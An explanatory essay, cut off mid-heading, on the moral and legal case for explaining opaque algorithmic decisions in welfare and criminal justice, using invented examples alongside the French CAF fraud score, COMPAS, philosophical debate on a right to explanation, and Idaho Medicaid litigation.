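# The case for and against explaining opaque AI decisions in welfare and criminal justice

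## What makes a decision opaque and what an explanation can be

Governments use software to make decisions about individuals, or to advise the officials who make them. A decision is opaque when the person it affects cannot learn the reasons for it because they are secret, too technical or too complex. Lawmakers, courts and researchers disagree about whether the state owes that person an explanation and what would count as one.

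Most of the disputes come from welfare and criminal justice. In welfare, software works out whether someone is eligible for a benefit, how much money or care they receive, and which claims an inspector should check for fraud. In criminal justice, judges and parole boards consult scores when they decide on bail, sentence or release, and prosecutors present forensic evidence that software has matched to a defendant. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) also covers child welfare, schools, job centres and housing, and points out that the things officials want to predict, such as the risk of reoffending or the need for help, often have no settled definition. In the United States, the constitutional rule of due process applies to both welfare and criminal justice because it requires fair procedure before the state takes away liberty or property,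 and property includes many benefits.

Much of the software in dispute is a fixed formula, with rules and weights written by people. In machine learning, a program derives the weights from past cases. This difference affects what an explanation can contain more than whether the person affected ever receives one.

### A fraud score with four inputs

Marta, an invented claimant, receives housing benefit. Her agency gives every claimant a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something, here to claim more than the rules allow. The score comes from a fixed formula. Officials picked four inputs and set the points for each. A total of 7 or more stops the payment until an inspector has checked the file.

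| Input | Points | Marta's file | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of address in the past two years | 2 for each | 1 | 2 |
| Earnings that vary by more than a fifth from month to month | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Adult child in the household | 2 | no | 0 |
| Forms returned late in the past year | 1 for each | 2 | 2 |

The sum is 2 + 3 + 0 + 2 = 7, so the payment stops. Marta gets a letter stating only that the agency has selected her claim for review.

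The family benefit offices in France, the Caisses d'allocations familiales (CAF), use a real score of this kind, with a longer sum, to rank files for inspection. According to CAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), statisticians built the current score from random checks of 12,000 files, 18 percent of which contained an overpayment of at least 600 euros that had run for at least six months. They used logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each factor a weight, adds the weights and converts the sum into a probability. They chose it because people can read the result. In the version for older claims, a child over 19 in the household multiplies the odds of such an overpayment by 1.5, which would raise a 20 percent probability (odds of 1 to 4) to about 27 percent (1.5 to 4). The weights come from data, as in machine learning, but the agency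 then freezes them for several years, so in daily use this score is a fixed formula too.

### Three sources of opacity

Marta's letter is opaque because the agency keeps the four inputs secret, though it could print them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes the two usual defences of deliberate secrecy, which are that people who know the criteria will manipulate them and that the criteria are a trade secret, often one that belongs to the company that sold the software.

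A decision can be opaque because its formula is secret, even if the formula is simple. In a question to the French government, a member of the National Assembly described an earlier CAF score as plain addition. Each variable carried a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, and the program converted the total into a risk between 0 and 1. The national fund that runs the score had refused to release the code in use before it published the current version in January 2026, according to the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026). Without the code, a family under inspection could not follow the sum any better than if it had come from a neural network, a model with too many learned weights for anyone to trace its calculation.

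Lack of technical knowledge is a separate source of opacity, and publication alone would not remove it. It would remain if Marta's agency posted its formula as program code, or if a French claimant received a table of odds ratios. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) follows Jenna Burrell's 2016 analysis in tying opacity to the user as well as the system, so something understandable in principle can stay opaque in practice. Even an engineer who understands how every part of a large model works may have no feasible way to examine all of its connections.

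Finally, a system can be too complex for even its designers to understand. A machine-learning program may use relations between inputs and outputs that don't match any reason a person would give. Cofone and Strandburg think decision-makers exaggerate this obstacle. The authority chose the model, and it can publish the training objective and data for even the least readable one.

Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. An order to publish ends secrecy. A claimant who cannot read a formula needs a translation into ordinary language or an expert to help her. When the model itself is too complex, publication and help with reading it are not enough, and the authority has to use a simpler model or settle for an approximate account of the one it has.

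### One decision, explained four ways

An individual explanation is an account, addressed to the affected person, of why a particular decision came out as it did. System disclosure means publishing how the whole system works or opening it to inspection, including its rules, source code, data or error rates. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a similar distinction in *What goes into an explanation?* between "outcome-based" explanations of a particular decision and "process-based" explanations of how an organisation designs and runs its system. Marta's agency could answer her in at least four ways.

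It could state the general rule: inspectors check a file when a score based on changes of address, uneven earnings, adult children at home and late forms reaches a threshold. Marta would then know which of her records to look up. She could also object to one of the factors, or notice that something important is missing. Noticing omissions matters in court too. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) notes that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American bail and parole decisions, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges must take that into account themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Marta still could not tell from the general rule which factors counted against her.

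A table showing how much each factor in her file counted would settle that. She could use it to redo the sum and see that her uneven earnings counted most against her. She would also see two forms recorded as late, one of which she remembers handing in a week early.

A third reply is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in a person's data would have changed the decision. With one fewer late form, Marta would have scored 6 and kept her payment. The reader doesn't have to do any arithmetic, and the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that an authority can produce such a statement easily, without opening up the model. They also stress that several counterfactuals are usually true at once. Marta would have scored 5 without the change of address, and 4 if her earnings had been steady. The agency chooses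 which of these to tell her, and if it chooses the earnings, she may never look at the forms.

Disclosing the whole system would add the points for every possible case, the reasons behind them and the record of results. Suppose the agency scored 10,000 claimants last year and 1,000 of them reached 7. Inspectors found overpayments in 200 of those files and nothing wrong in the other 800, so four flags in five were false alarms. Random checks among the remaining 9,000 claimants suggest that the score missed about 300 overpayments, or about three in five of the total. Among claimants with correct payments, the score flagged 30 percent of those with uneven earnings (570 of 1,900) and 3 percent of those with steady earnings (230 of 7,600).

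None of these figures proves that Marta's own flag was a mistake. But she, or more probably a lawyer, an auditor or a journalist, can use them to challenge the three points for uneven earnings, the threshold, or the practice of stopping payments before anyone has looked at the file. Cofone and Strandburg want authorities to disclose error rates early for this reason, and because the figures expose no trade secret and give claimants nothing to manipulate. The CAF has published one related figure for its previous score. Of the 166,000 checks that the score prompted in 2024, 7 percent found fraud. A high score was evidently a weak sign of fraud, though some of the other checks were still useful because inspectors also look for honest mistakes in claimants' declarations.

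### Interpretable models and after-the-fact explanations

Marta's score comes from an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. All the individual explanations above come directly from that model. If the agency replaced it with a neural network trained on several hundred facts about each claimant, no short table would reproduce the calculation. The agency would need an after-the-fact explanation, which a second method produces for a model nobody can read directly. Some of these methods change the inputs slightly and record how the output changes. Others build a simple model that imitates the complicated one. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, warns that these explanations only approximate what the original model did and become less reliable as the model gets more complex.

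Rudin goes further. If the imitation matched the original perfectly, the authority could use it in place of the original, so the two must differ somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the network in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and Marta cannot know which group she is in. Even when the results agree, the imitation may have used different factors. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in American data, so an imitation could predict nearly as well with a rule about race. The defendant would then read that the model predicted an arrest "because they are black" when it never used race. Rudin would rather call such outputs summaries of predictions than explanations.

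An auditor who wants to know roughly what drives a network across thousands of files can accept explanations that don't fully match how it works, but such a mismatch is a serious defect in an explanation given to one person whose payment was stopped. Counterfactuals avoid part of this problem because the agency can run Marta's altered file through the network itself and check the result. The counterfactual is then true of the network, though it doesn't explain why the network behaves that way. Rudin's remedy is to use interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions. Whether that reduces accuracy is a separate dispute.

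### Justification, contestation and recourse

Marta may understand every step of the calculation and still ask what entitles the agency to stop her rent money because of it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision was made, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. The CAF's document explains a score through odds ratios and also offers some justification for keeping certain sensitive factors and dropping others. A factor could stay only if the benefit rules accounted for its link with overpayments. The ages of children passed that test because entitlement depends on them, while the claimant's sex and address failed it. Huang and Grote use "justification" more broadly, for everything that bears on whether an authority may use a model on a whole population. That includes the choice of threshold. If Marta's agency raised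 it to 8, she would keep her payment but more overpayments would go undetected, and statistics cannot settle how many false alarms are acceptable for each overpayment detected.

Contestation means challenging a decision as wrong and seeking its reversal. Marta has a good case if the office logged one of her forms late by mistake, because her correct score would then be 6. Such errors become likely when a score needs many entries. COMPAS takes more than 130, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1 percent of them, over half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes another ground for contesting a decision, which is evidence that the score left out. Even if both forms were late and 7 is the right total, pay slips and bank statements may show that Marta declared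 every payment she received.

How much a person challenging a decision must show depends on what she is asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is good enough to start a review from evidence that is good enough to overturn the decision, and they define contestability by the lower standard. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) leaves open whether the explanation that helps a person decide to object will also serve for the review that follows. Besides an explanation, she needs someone with the power to reverse the decision and a record of the inputs and the rule, because she cannot challenge them without one. If an official has the final say, she also needs to know how the official used the score. In France an inspector makes the choice, and CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) mentions that the planning of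 inspection rounds can influence it, a factor that even a complete account of the score would leave out.

Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a person who seeks recourse accepts the decision as correct, unlike a person who contests it. If Marta returns every form on time for a year and nothing else changes, she will score 5. This advice is useful, but it would be a poor answer to someone whose form was never late, because she would have to make up for the office's mistake.

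Recourse also differs from gaming, which means changing one's behaviour or answers to get a better score without changing what the score should measure. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure seriously raises this danger only if four conditions hold. The input must be a loose stand-in for what the authority cares about, and the disclosed information must concern something people can change, which rules out age or a past conviction. The change must be worth the effort or expense, and it must improve the score without improving the person's true eligibility. A record of late forms meets all four conditions, since a dishonest claimant can post every form on time and still claim too much. When an honest claimant posts every form on time, Cofone and Strandburg do not call it gaming, because she looks no more eligible than she is.

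### The main claims on each side

Those who want the state to explain its decisions claim that:

- people who know the grounds of a decision can find errors and get them corrected;
- the state owes reasons to the people it governs, out of respect for them and as a condition of legitimate power.

Those who would refuse or limit explanations claim that:

- models simple enough to explain predict less accurately;
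- explanations take money and staff time that agencies need for other work;
- people who learn the criteria will game them;
- disclosure destroys trade secrets and the incentive to develop better software;
- most people cannot understand or use the explanations they would receive.

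## The moral arguments for and against a right to explanation

An explanation would help Marta, but a right to one is a stronger demand because it would oblige the agency to explain even when doing so costs money, takes staff time or restricts the software it can use. Much of the recent debate about such a right responds to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), which derives the right from people's need to stand up for themselves in institutions they cannot leave.

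### Vredenburgh's argument

Vredenburgh borrows her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats a right as a limit on what a person or institution may decide at its own discretion. Such limits are a burden on decision-makers and sometimes on third parties, so a proposed right has to meet conditions. Her argument has five steps:

1. A limit on discretion is a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a tolerable cost.
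2. People under hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy".
3. Opacity threatens that interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

A cost is tolerable, on this view, if no one affected could reasonably reject the arrangement.

Informed self-advocacy is a person's ability to represent her interests and values to the people who make the rules, adjust her conduct to the rules to reach her goals, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Marta would do the first if she commented on a draft policy for fraud checks, the second if she arranged her paperwork to avoid a flag, and the third if she disputed the late form. These abilities support one another, since planning around rules makes little sense for someone who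 cannot get errors corrected.

Vredenburgh thinks the interest is weighty because hierarchies distribute authority unequally and spread knowledge across many people. Officials can impose duties and penalties while knowing only part of what matters to the people below them. She limits the claim to non-voluntary institutions, meaning those that either exercise power people cannot avoid or distribute goods they can hardly do without. The second condition covers Marta, even though she could in theory stop claiming housing benefit.

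A criminal court meets the first condition. Owen, an invented defendant, is awaiting trial, and the judge deciding whether to release him consults a risk score from a fixed checklist, with points for being under 25, for each earlier arrest and for each missed court date. Vredenburgh's example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without learning the charge. She points out that punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to obey the rules. Owen is better off than Josef K. in this respect, because he knows the charge, he could learn in advance from the criminal law what to avoid, and detention before trial isn't supposed to be a punishment. His strongest complaint concerns accountability. If one of the arrests on his record belongs to another man, nobody is likely to notice unless Owen learns that it added points to his score.

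The third step of the argument doesn't depend on computers. Power and complexity make bureaucracies opaque with or without software, as in Kafka's court. Vredenburgh's right to explanation therefore covers a caseworker's unwritten habits as well as a fixed formula or a neural network.

The fourth step is more open to doubt. A claimant might need only evidence that something has gone wrong. Vredenburgh considers Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 without getting any. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on the applications' personality tests. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint without ever seeing an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that the father was a retired lawyer. Most people who learn that some factor counted against them cannot tell whether it should have, because they don't know what the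 factor is meant to indicate. Marta, told only that she lost 3 points for uneven earnings, is in that position. But the Behm case seems to show the value of legal expertise at least as much as that of explanation, and Vredenburgh's proposal includes both.

### What authorities would have to provide

Vredenburgh asks for two types of explanation, both of which include the rule behind the decision. A "rule-based normative explanation" also gives the main reasons for the rule or for applying it. Marta's agency would tell her that uneven earnings count because they often lead to mistakes in declared income, and that it stops payments at 7 points because overpaid money is hard to recover. She could then object that this difficulty is a better reason for a quick inspection than for leaving her without money for rent. Owen would learn why the court treats an arrest without a conviction as a sign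 of danger, and his lawyer could contest that reasoning.

A "rule-based causal explanation" adds what generally causes the outcome the rule is concerned with. Suppose claimants who check the office's record of their earnings every month build up fewer overpayments. That is a fact about the whole population, unlike a counterfactual about Marta's own score. Vredenburgh prefers the population-level fact partly because it discourages gaming, since a person who acts on it improves the thing the agency cares about. But Marta could check her record every month and still score 7, because the formula has no input for checking. A causal explanation is even less useful to Owen before the hearing. He can resolve to attend every future court date, but he can't change his age or his past arrests.

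A dilemma about cost complicates the fifth step. Short, general explanations cost little to produce but may leave out what a person needs in order to act. Detailed ones are accurate, but few people can use them, and an agency that tailored each explanation to its reader would have to collect more data and employ more staff. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free experts and advocates who can help them apply it. She mentions a pilot scheme in Indiana that automated decisions on welfare eligibility. People received denial notices for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. An expert who sees many files can also notice patterns that no single claimant could.

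For a fixed formula like Marta's, much of this dilemma disappears. The agency has already added up her points, so it could print the table at almost no cost. Vredenburgh argues that people can usually correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. Her example is an Australian scheme that averaged yearly income over fortnights, where people could challenge their debts once the method was publicized. But that mistake was in the method, while Marta's is in the data, so she would need the expert to open her file or an individual explanation that lists the entries.

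When nobody can read a machine-learning system, the high-level rule has to come from an after-the-fact explanation, which Vredenburgh accepts may be only approximately true. In *Algorithmic Explainability*, the legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) call explainable AI "fool's gold" and would rather policymakers face the trade-offs directly. Their criticism is serious for someone like Owen, who could spend his hearing attacking a factor the real model never used.

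Vredenburgh is stricter about such cases than her general formula suggests. In her view, people have no right to an explanation when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high, an abstract explanation may be enough if the decision distributes benefits, but if it distributes harms or entitlements, she rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to conform to the rules. Detention is a harm, and housing benefit is an entitlement for anyone who meets the legal conditions, so most of the disputed decisions in welfare and criminal justice fall under her strictest standard.

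Cordasco and Véliz (2026) question whether self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. An explanation that serves self-advocacy must be true and open to an independent check. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in "open-ended decision environments", where decision-makers have to discover the criteria as they go, so full explanations would make decisions worse. The objection has less force against Marta's claim to the benefit itself, because the law stipulates who is eligible. It has more force against a prediction that she will be overpaid or that Owen will reoffend, which depends on whatever factors turn out to be informative. Even then, they allow that legality, fairness and trust can justify a full explanation. A public agency has to show a legal basis for what it does, so their conclusion probably relaxes the duty to explain more for private employers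 than for the state.

### Results, respect and legitimacy

People may want the state to explain its decisions for different reasons, and an objection that defeats one reason may not affect another. Imagine that an auditor silently corrected every mistake in Marta's file before it affected her. If explanations matter only for their results, such as fewer errors, she would no longer need one. If the agency owes her reasons out of respect, it would still have failed her, because it would not have treated her as someone who can follow and answer an argument. Sarid and Ben-Zvi defend a view of this kind in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, holding that giving adequate reasons is a significant part of respecting a person's agency, and that officials compromise it when they build inscrutable predictions into their decisions. They also worry that the effects will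 slowly accumulate, leaving less and less of public life explainable to human beings.

Another argument rests on legitimacy, the authority's right to decide, in which people other than Marta also have a stake. The political philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who authorise a power must be able to determine that officials use it properly. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, wants explanations that help the public scrutinise state power, and criticises both counterfactuals and system disclosure for promising to empower citizens but leaving them dependent in new ways. On this view, the agency might owe the public a defence of the 3 points for uneven earnings even if no claimant asked for one, but it might not owe Marta the table of her own points. For courts, *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) connects the right to explanation with procedural justice and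 the values of contestation. Here the individual matters again, since Owen must be able to answer the evidence against him.

Vredenburgh's argument is only partly instrumental. She calls explanations a means to self-advocacy, so she would have to accept an alternative that protected it better. But good results alone would not satisfy her, because she values self-advocacy as a condition of fair and legitimate institutions.

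The difference matters most when requiring explanations reduces accuracy. Marta's formula wrongly flagged 800 claimants last year. Suppose that a neural network would have caught just as many overpayments and wrongly flagged only 500, but without usable explanations. If explanations let a fraction *p* of the 800 get the flag lifted at once, and nobody can do so without one, the formula leaves 800 × (1 − *p*) people with a wrongful stop. Someone who cares only about results would therefore prefer the formula only if *p* is above 37.5 percent. Whether real systems present this choice is a factual question about accuracy. If they do, a defender of respect or legitimacy can still prefer the formula when *p* is 10 percent, but must then justify 220 more wrongful stops a year (720 against 500) to the people affected. The literature on respect offers little guidance on how many additional wrongful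 stops are acceptable.

### Whether software can have reasons

Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would benefit people but doubts that anyone can supply the right ones. She starts from the common view that whatever made a difference to an event at least partly explains it. Someone refused a mortgage may learn that her lack of a long loan history made the difference, and she may reasonably ask why loan history matters. A long history could be evidence of responsible borrowing, or it could simply go along with wealth. The second answer would suggest that the lender is entrenching inequality, so she needs to know why loan history matters to judge whether the decision was fair.

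Taylor sees three problems with a right to explanation. It is uncertain whether anyone can reliably identify the factors that made a difference to a complex system's decision. Reasons are even harder to get, since only people give them, and she thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained on you. Meeting the demand would also expose institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced, so the case for a right would have to outweigh a very large burden.

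The analogy with the cloud fails for Marta's score because officials chose the four inputs and set the points, and she can ask them why. Even when a machine-learning program derives the weights, officials decide what it should predict, which data it may use and what happens to people above the threshold. Taylor grants that software may have reasons "by proxy", those of the institution that uses it, but adds that institutions usually conceal them. Many agencies do, but that is hardly an objection to a right whose purpose is to end the concealment. Taylor accepts that people could reasonably ask a company for its reasons if it became more open.

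Vredenburgh also asks for less than Taylor supposes. Her normative explanations consist of the considerations that count in favour of a rule, not the motives that actually moved a decision-maker. A neural network has no motives, but an agency can still try to defend its decision to act on the network's output. This burden is also less new for the state than for a bank, since administrative law and due process already require many public bodies to justify what they do.

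The philosopher Scott Robbins makes a related objection. He argues that explanations are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and that these people could write the rules themselves without machine learning. His conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because people can often recognise a bad reason before they can list all the good ones. The CAF, for instance, could exclude the claimant's sex and address from its score without knowing in advance which of the remaining factors would predict overpayments or how much weight each deserved.

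### Judging systems by their outcomes

Taylor's alternative is to judge automated decisions by their effects. If a system consistently favours the rich or promotes racist judicial policies, that is enough to condemn it, and nobody has to work out why it does so. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on the misogynist's mind.

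Data on outcomes can provide much of what people want from explanations. The high rate of false alarms among claimants with uneven earnings is strong evidence against Marta's score, and an auditor could collect such figures for a neural network as easily as for a checklist. But these figures cannot show whether the office logged Marta's form correctly. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve fairness and individual autonomy. It serves respect least, because a person who asks why her payment stopped cannot get an answer from statistics.

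In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026), the philosopher Stefan Buijsman replies on the critics' own terms, arguing that an accurate tool can leave final decisions no better, or make them worse, when a human has the last word. In one experiment he describes, participants judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5 percent of the time alone and 53.9 percent with advice from a system that was right 86 percent of the time, largely because they kept their own answer in 72 percent of disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, and those with an 85 percent accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

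These results are evidence against assuming that decisions will improve in line with a system's accuracy when measured in isolation. They don't establish that explanations would have helped, and Buijsman concedes that the explanations currently available for AI systems usually don't. He proposes that a human should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque tool. For example, an opaque model could be used to select Marta's file for inspection, as long as the inspector stopped her payment based only on pay slips and bank statements. This would fix the worst feature of Marta's case, that the flag itself cut off her money. She still wouldn't know why the agency picked her for inspection, and the inspections are themselves a burden on honest people with irregular jobs who are selected repeatedly.

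### The case that no general right exists

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) make the most direct attack on the right in *No right to an explanation*. They distinguish three popular versions: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right that follows from public reason (the idea that a state must justify its power in terms its citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each version is superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or worse than some alternative at securing the goods people want from it.

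All three failings are easy to imagine in Marta's case. If a tribunal would rehear her claim from the beginning using her pay slips, she could win without learning her score and wouldn't need an explanation. If the score came from a neural network, a faithful and readable explanation might be impossible. And if the agency's forms department routinely logged post late, fixing that would help more people than sending out explanations. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, had raised a similar worry about individual rights, which have put unreasonable burdens on ordinary people in privacy law. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", an illusion of remedy, and want more attention given to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf. Unlike Karlan and Kugelberg, they would keep individual rights as one tool among several.

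Karlan and Kugelberg also accuse the right's defenders of arbitrarily demanding more justification for certain automated decisions than for other government policies. Governments base many policies on social and natural science that few citizens can follow, and nobody claims a personal right to an explanation of, say, the epidemiology behind a vaccination schedule. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

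Part of the charge of arbitrariness does not apply to Vredenburgh, whose right to explanation covers opaque bureaucracies of every kind. A policy that applies to everybody also differs from a decision that singles out one person. A vaccination schedule contains no record of Marta that might be wrong. If she is wrongly flagged, she may be the only one who knows the relevant facts, such as the day she handed in a form.

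The argument from rarity is harder to assess. Most of the flags in Marta's agency were false alarms, but inspectors would clear most of those people even without an explanation. An explanation would help only where it sped up the correction or revealed a mistake that the inspector would have repeated, and finding out how often that happens requires evidence. Vredenburgh would reply that an appeals process does nothing for people who cannot tell whether they should use it. Nobody can identify the rare cases beforehand, so an authority that wants to catch them must also explain many correct decisions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time and money an explanation takes, which is often very little for a fixed formula.

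The objection that other remedies work better is also an objection to explanation as a means. Someone who thinks respect requires an explanation can agree that the repair in the forms department would prevent more errors and still think that Marta deserves a reply. The objection that explanation is impossible is more troubling for them, since no one can have a duty to provide what cannot exist. They would naturally respond that the agency chose the unreadable model and could have chosen another.

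### Comparing software with officials and judges

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A judge who detains a defendant can't inspect her own brain, and she may have constructed the reasons she gives after making the decision. The bioethicist Alex London makes the same comparison in medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments that work for reasons they don't understand. He concludes that accuracy should come first where causal knowledge is lacking.

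The law professor Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), finds no stable, general difference in opacity between humans and machines. Other people's minds are black boxes too, he writes, yet people deal with one another successfully without a theory of how the brain produces decisions. Courts use elaborate rules of evidence to test human testimony, and computer scientists have their own tools for testing models, including records of how a program ran and experiments with altered inputs.

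Zerilli and colleagues think that an explanation of a decision tool should resemble the reasons people give each other rather than describe the tool's internal architecture. This view is largely compatible with Vredenburgh's normative explanations, and it would certainly allow Marta to ask why uneven earnings count. The charge of a double standard is strongest against someone who would accept a caseworker's hunch but reject a neural network solely because nobody can trace its connections.

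The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure rejected this comparison in 2021, arguing that although an individual mind is opaque, public decisions seldom depend on one mind alone. Owen's judge has to hear his lawyer, give reasons in open court and face an appeal, partly because individual reasoning is unreliable. A higher court can check her stated reasons against the law and the record even if they were not what really moved her. Maclure therefore argues that an organisation that automates decisions should have to show that it can explain and justify them. This reply is persuasive for courts but weaker for an overworked benefit office whose decisions nobody reviews. Human decisions there may also need better explanations.

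Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh go further and, as Taylor reports, defend a higher standard of transparency for automated systems than for people. One argument for the higher standard is that people roughly know how other people go wrong, while machine errors can be much stranger. Buijsman mentions driving software that took the full moon for an orange traffic light. Another is that a badly chosen weight affects every claimant at once, while a prejudiced caseworker affects only her own files. Vredenburgh falls between the two camps, asking for requirements on algorithms "at least as stringent" as those on humans.

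### A human decision or a well-made machine decision

Huq rejects one proposed answer to opacity, a general right to have a human make state decisions that impose coercion or distribute benefits. He observes that no decision is purely mechanical, because people choose the type of model, collect and label the data, and adjust the program. A right to some human involvement would therefore be empty. To mean anything, the right must require human judgement after the system has classified someone.

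Huq then looks for a justification in accuracy, in the affected person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, in the state's duty to make reasoned and individual decisions, and in harmful effects on society as a whole. He finds none of them sufficient. On accuracy, he notes that American due process requires procedures that keep the risk of error acceptably low over many cases, not a correct result for every individual, and that machine learning will often make fewer errors than people do. But he regards the research on bail as ambiguous, since the benefits depend on how judges and other officials respond, and he notes that critics dispute whether anyone can predict violence by individuals.

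Huq would limit automation to what prediction can do, so the state should not use a machine where there is no measurable quantity to predict, or where the decision calls for moral judgement. In Owen's hearing, a model might estimate how likely he is to miss his trial date, but the judge would still have to make the moral judgement of whether that likelihood justifies locking up a man who has not been convicted. Within those limits, Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account of due process, privacy and equality.

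In statistics, a score is well calibrated if its probabilities match outcomes, so that about 20 percent of people with a stated risk of 20 percent do the thing predicted. Huq uses the term more broadly. If Marta's agency announced that a flagged claimant has a 20 percent chance of an overpayment, last year's results would support that figure, but Marta could still be one of the false alarms and have no way to show it. Huq recounts how an Arkansas woman was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake, and how the error was noticed only when one conscientious person looked into it.

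Huq's right could deal with such a case if its due process component let people contest the data, but they would have to know what the data were to do so. An explanation and a human decision are also separable, since an official can stop Marta's payment in person and refuse to tell her why, while a program can stop it automatically and print every point on the letter.

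## Medicaid home-care formulas in Idaho and Arkansas

Two American lawsuits over care for disabled people provide detailed evidence about how often an explanation exposes a mistake that would otherwise survive. Both concern Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people with low incomes that the federal government and the states fund together. Idaho and Arkansas each used a fixed formula, not a machine-learning system that keeps adjusting itself, to decide how much help at home a person could receive. Many people in both states then lost a large part of their care and could not find out why.

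### How Idaho calculated a care budget

The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in 2012 and concerns about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for a place in an institution but choose to live at home or in the community. Every year the state's Department of Health and Welfare gives each of them a budget that limits the services Medicaid will pay for. Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho describes the calculation in a *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). An assessor visits the participant, usually with a relative or guardian present, and fills in an inventory of needs about six pages long. For toileting, for example, the assessor chooses between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". Software then converts each answer into a dollar amount.

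The sum starts from a fixed amount called the constant. For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant in 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94, then adjusted for her other needs to reach a final figure. Analysts had derived the dollar values statistically from the records of earlier participants. The department knew it should recalculate them every year but never did.

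In July 2011 the department changed the formula's constant, variables and weights, and many budgets fell, according to a summary of the case by the legal research service Midpage. The ACLU of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs, gave individual figures in its *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2014). The budget of N.R., a 46-year-old woman with a profound intellectual disability, seizures and diabetes, fell from $44,752.87 to $34,077.76, although the assessor had noted no change in her needs. K.W., a 30-year-old man with severe epilepsy, needed monitoring around the clock. A hearing officer had restored his budget to $102,380 after finding that the only alternative was an institution, which would cost the state more. The next year the formula gave him a budget of $72,149.30.

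### What the letters left out

The 2011 letters gave the new amount but no reason for the drop. People who appealed could learn which answers the assessor had entered and the resulting total, but the department treated the arithmetic in between as a trade secret, a defence that software vendors also use in criminal trials. When Breann Mullic contested a 14.7 percent cut, the hearing officer replied that hearing officers had no authority to review the method. If the department had entered the correct information, the formula's result was the budget. Even a complete explanation of a badly chosen weight would therefore not have helped Mullic at that hearing.

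Winmill stopped the reductions and made the department let participants copy the documents behind their budgets. He also rejected three successive drafts of a better letter. One of them listed factors that might have lowered a budget. The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes him as saying that it failed to explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget". A general rule like the one Marta's agency might have sent her was therefore not enough.

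By 2016 the letters included a copy of the inventory and the dollar calculation, so participants had something like Marta's table of points. Winmill still wanted more explanation, because the entries in an Idaho assessment are themselves judgements. In his example, an assessor decides that a man has become better at dressing and expressing himself, and his budget falls. The third draft offered a box for changes that the assessor had "observed or verified". The man would know what to rebut if she had seen the improvement herself, but she could also tick the box after relying on somebody else's comments, without mentioning them, and he would not know where the finding came from. Winmill suggested separating "observed" from "verified" and requiring the assessor to explain in writing how she verified a change.

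### Goldberg v. Kelly and the Mathews test

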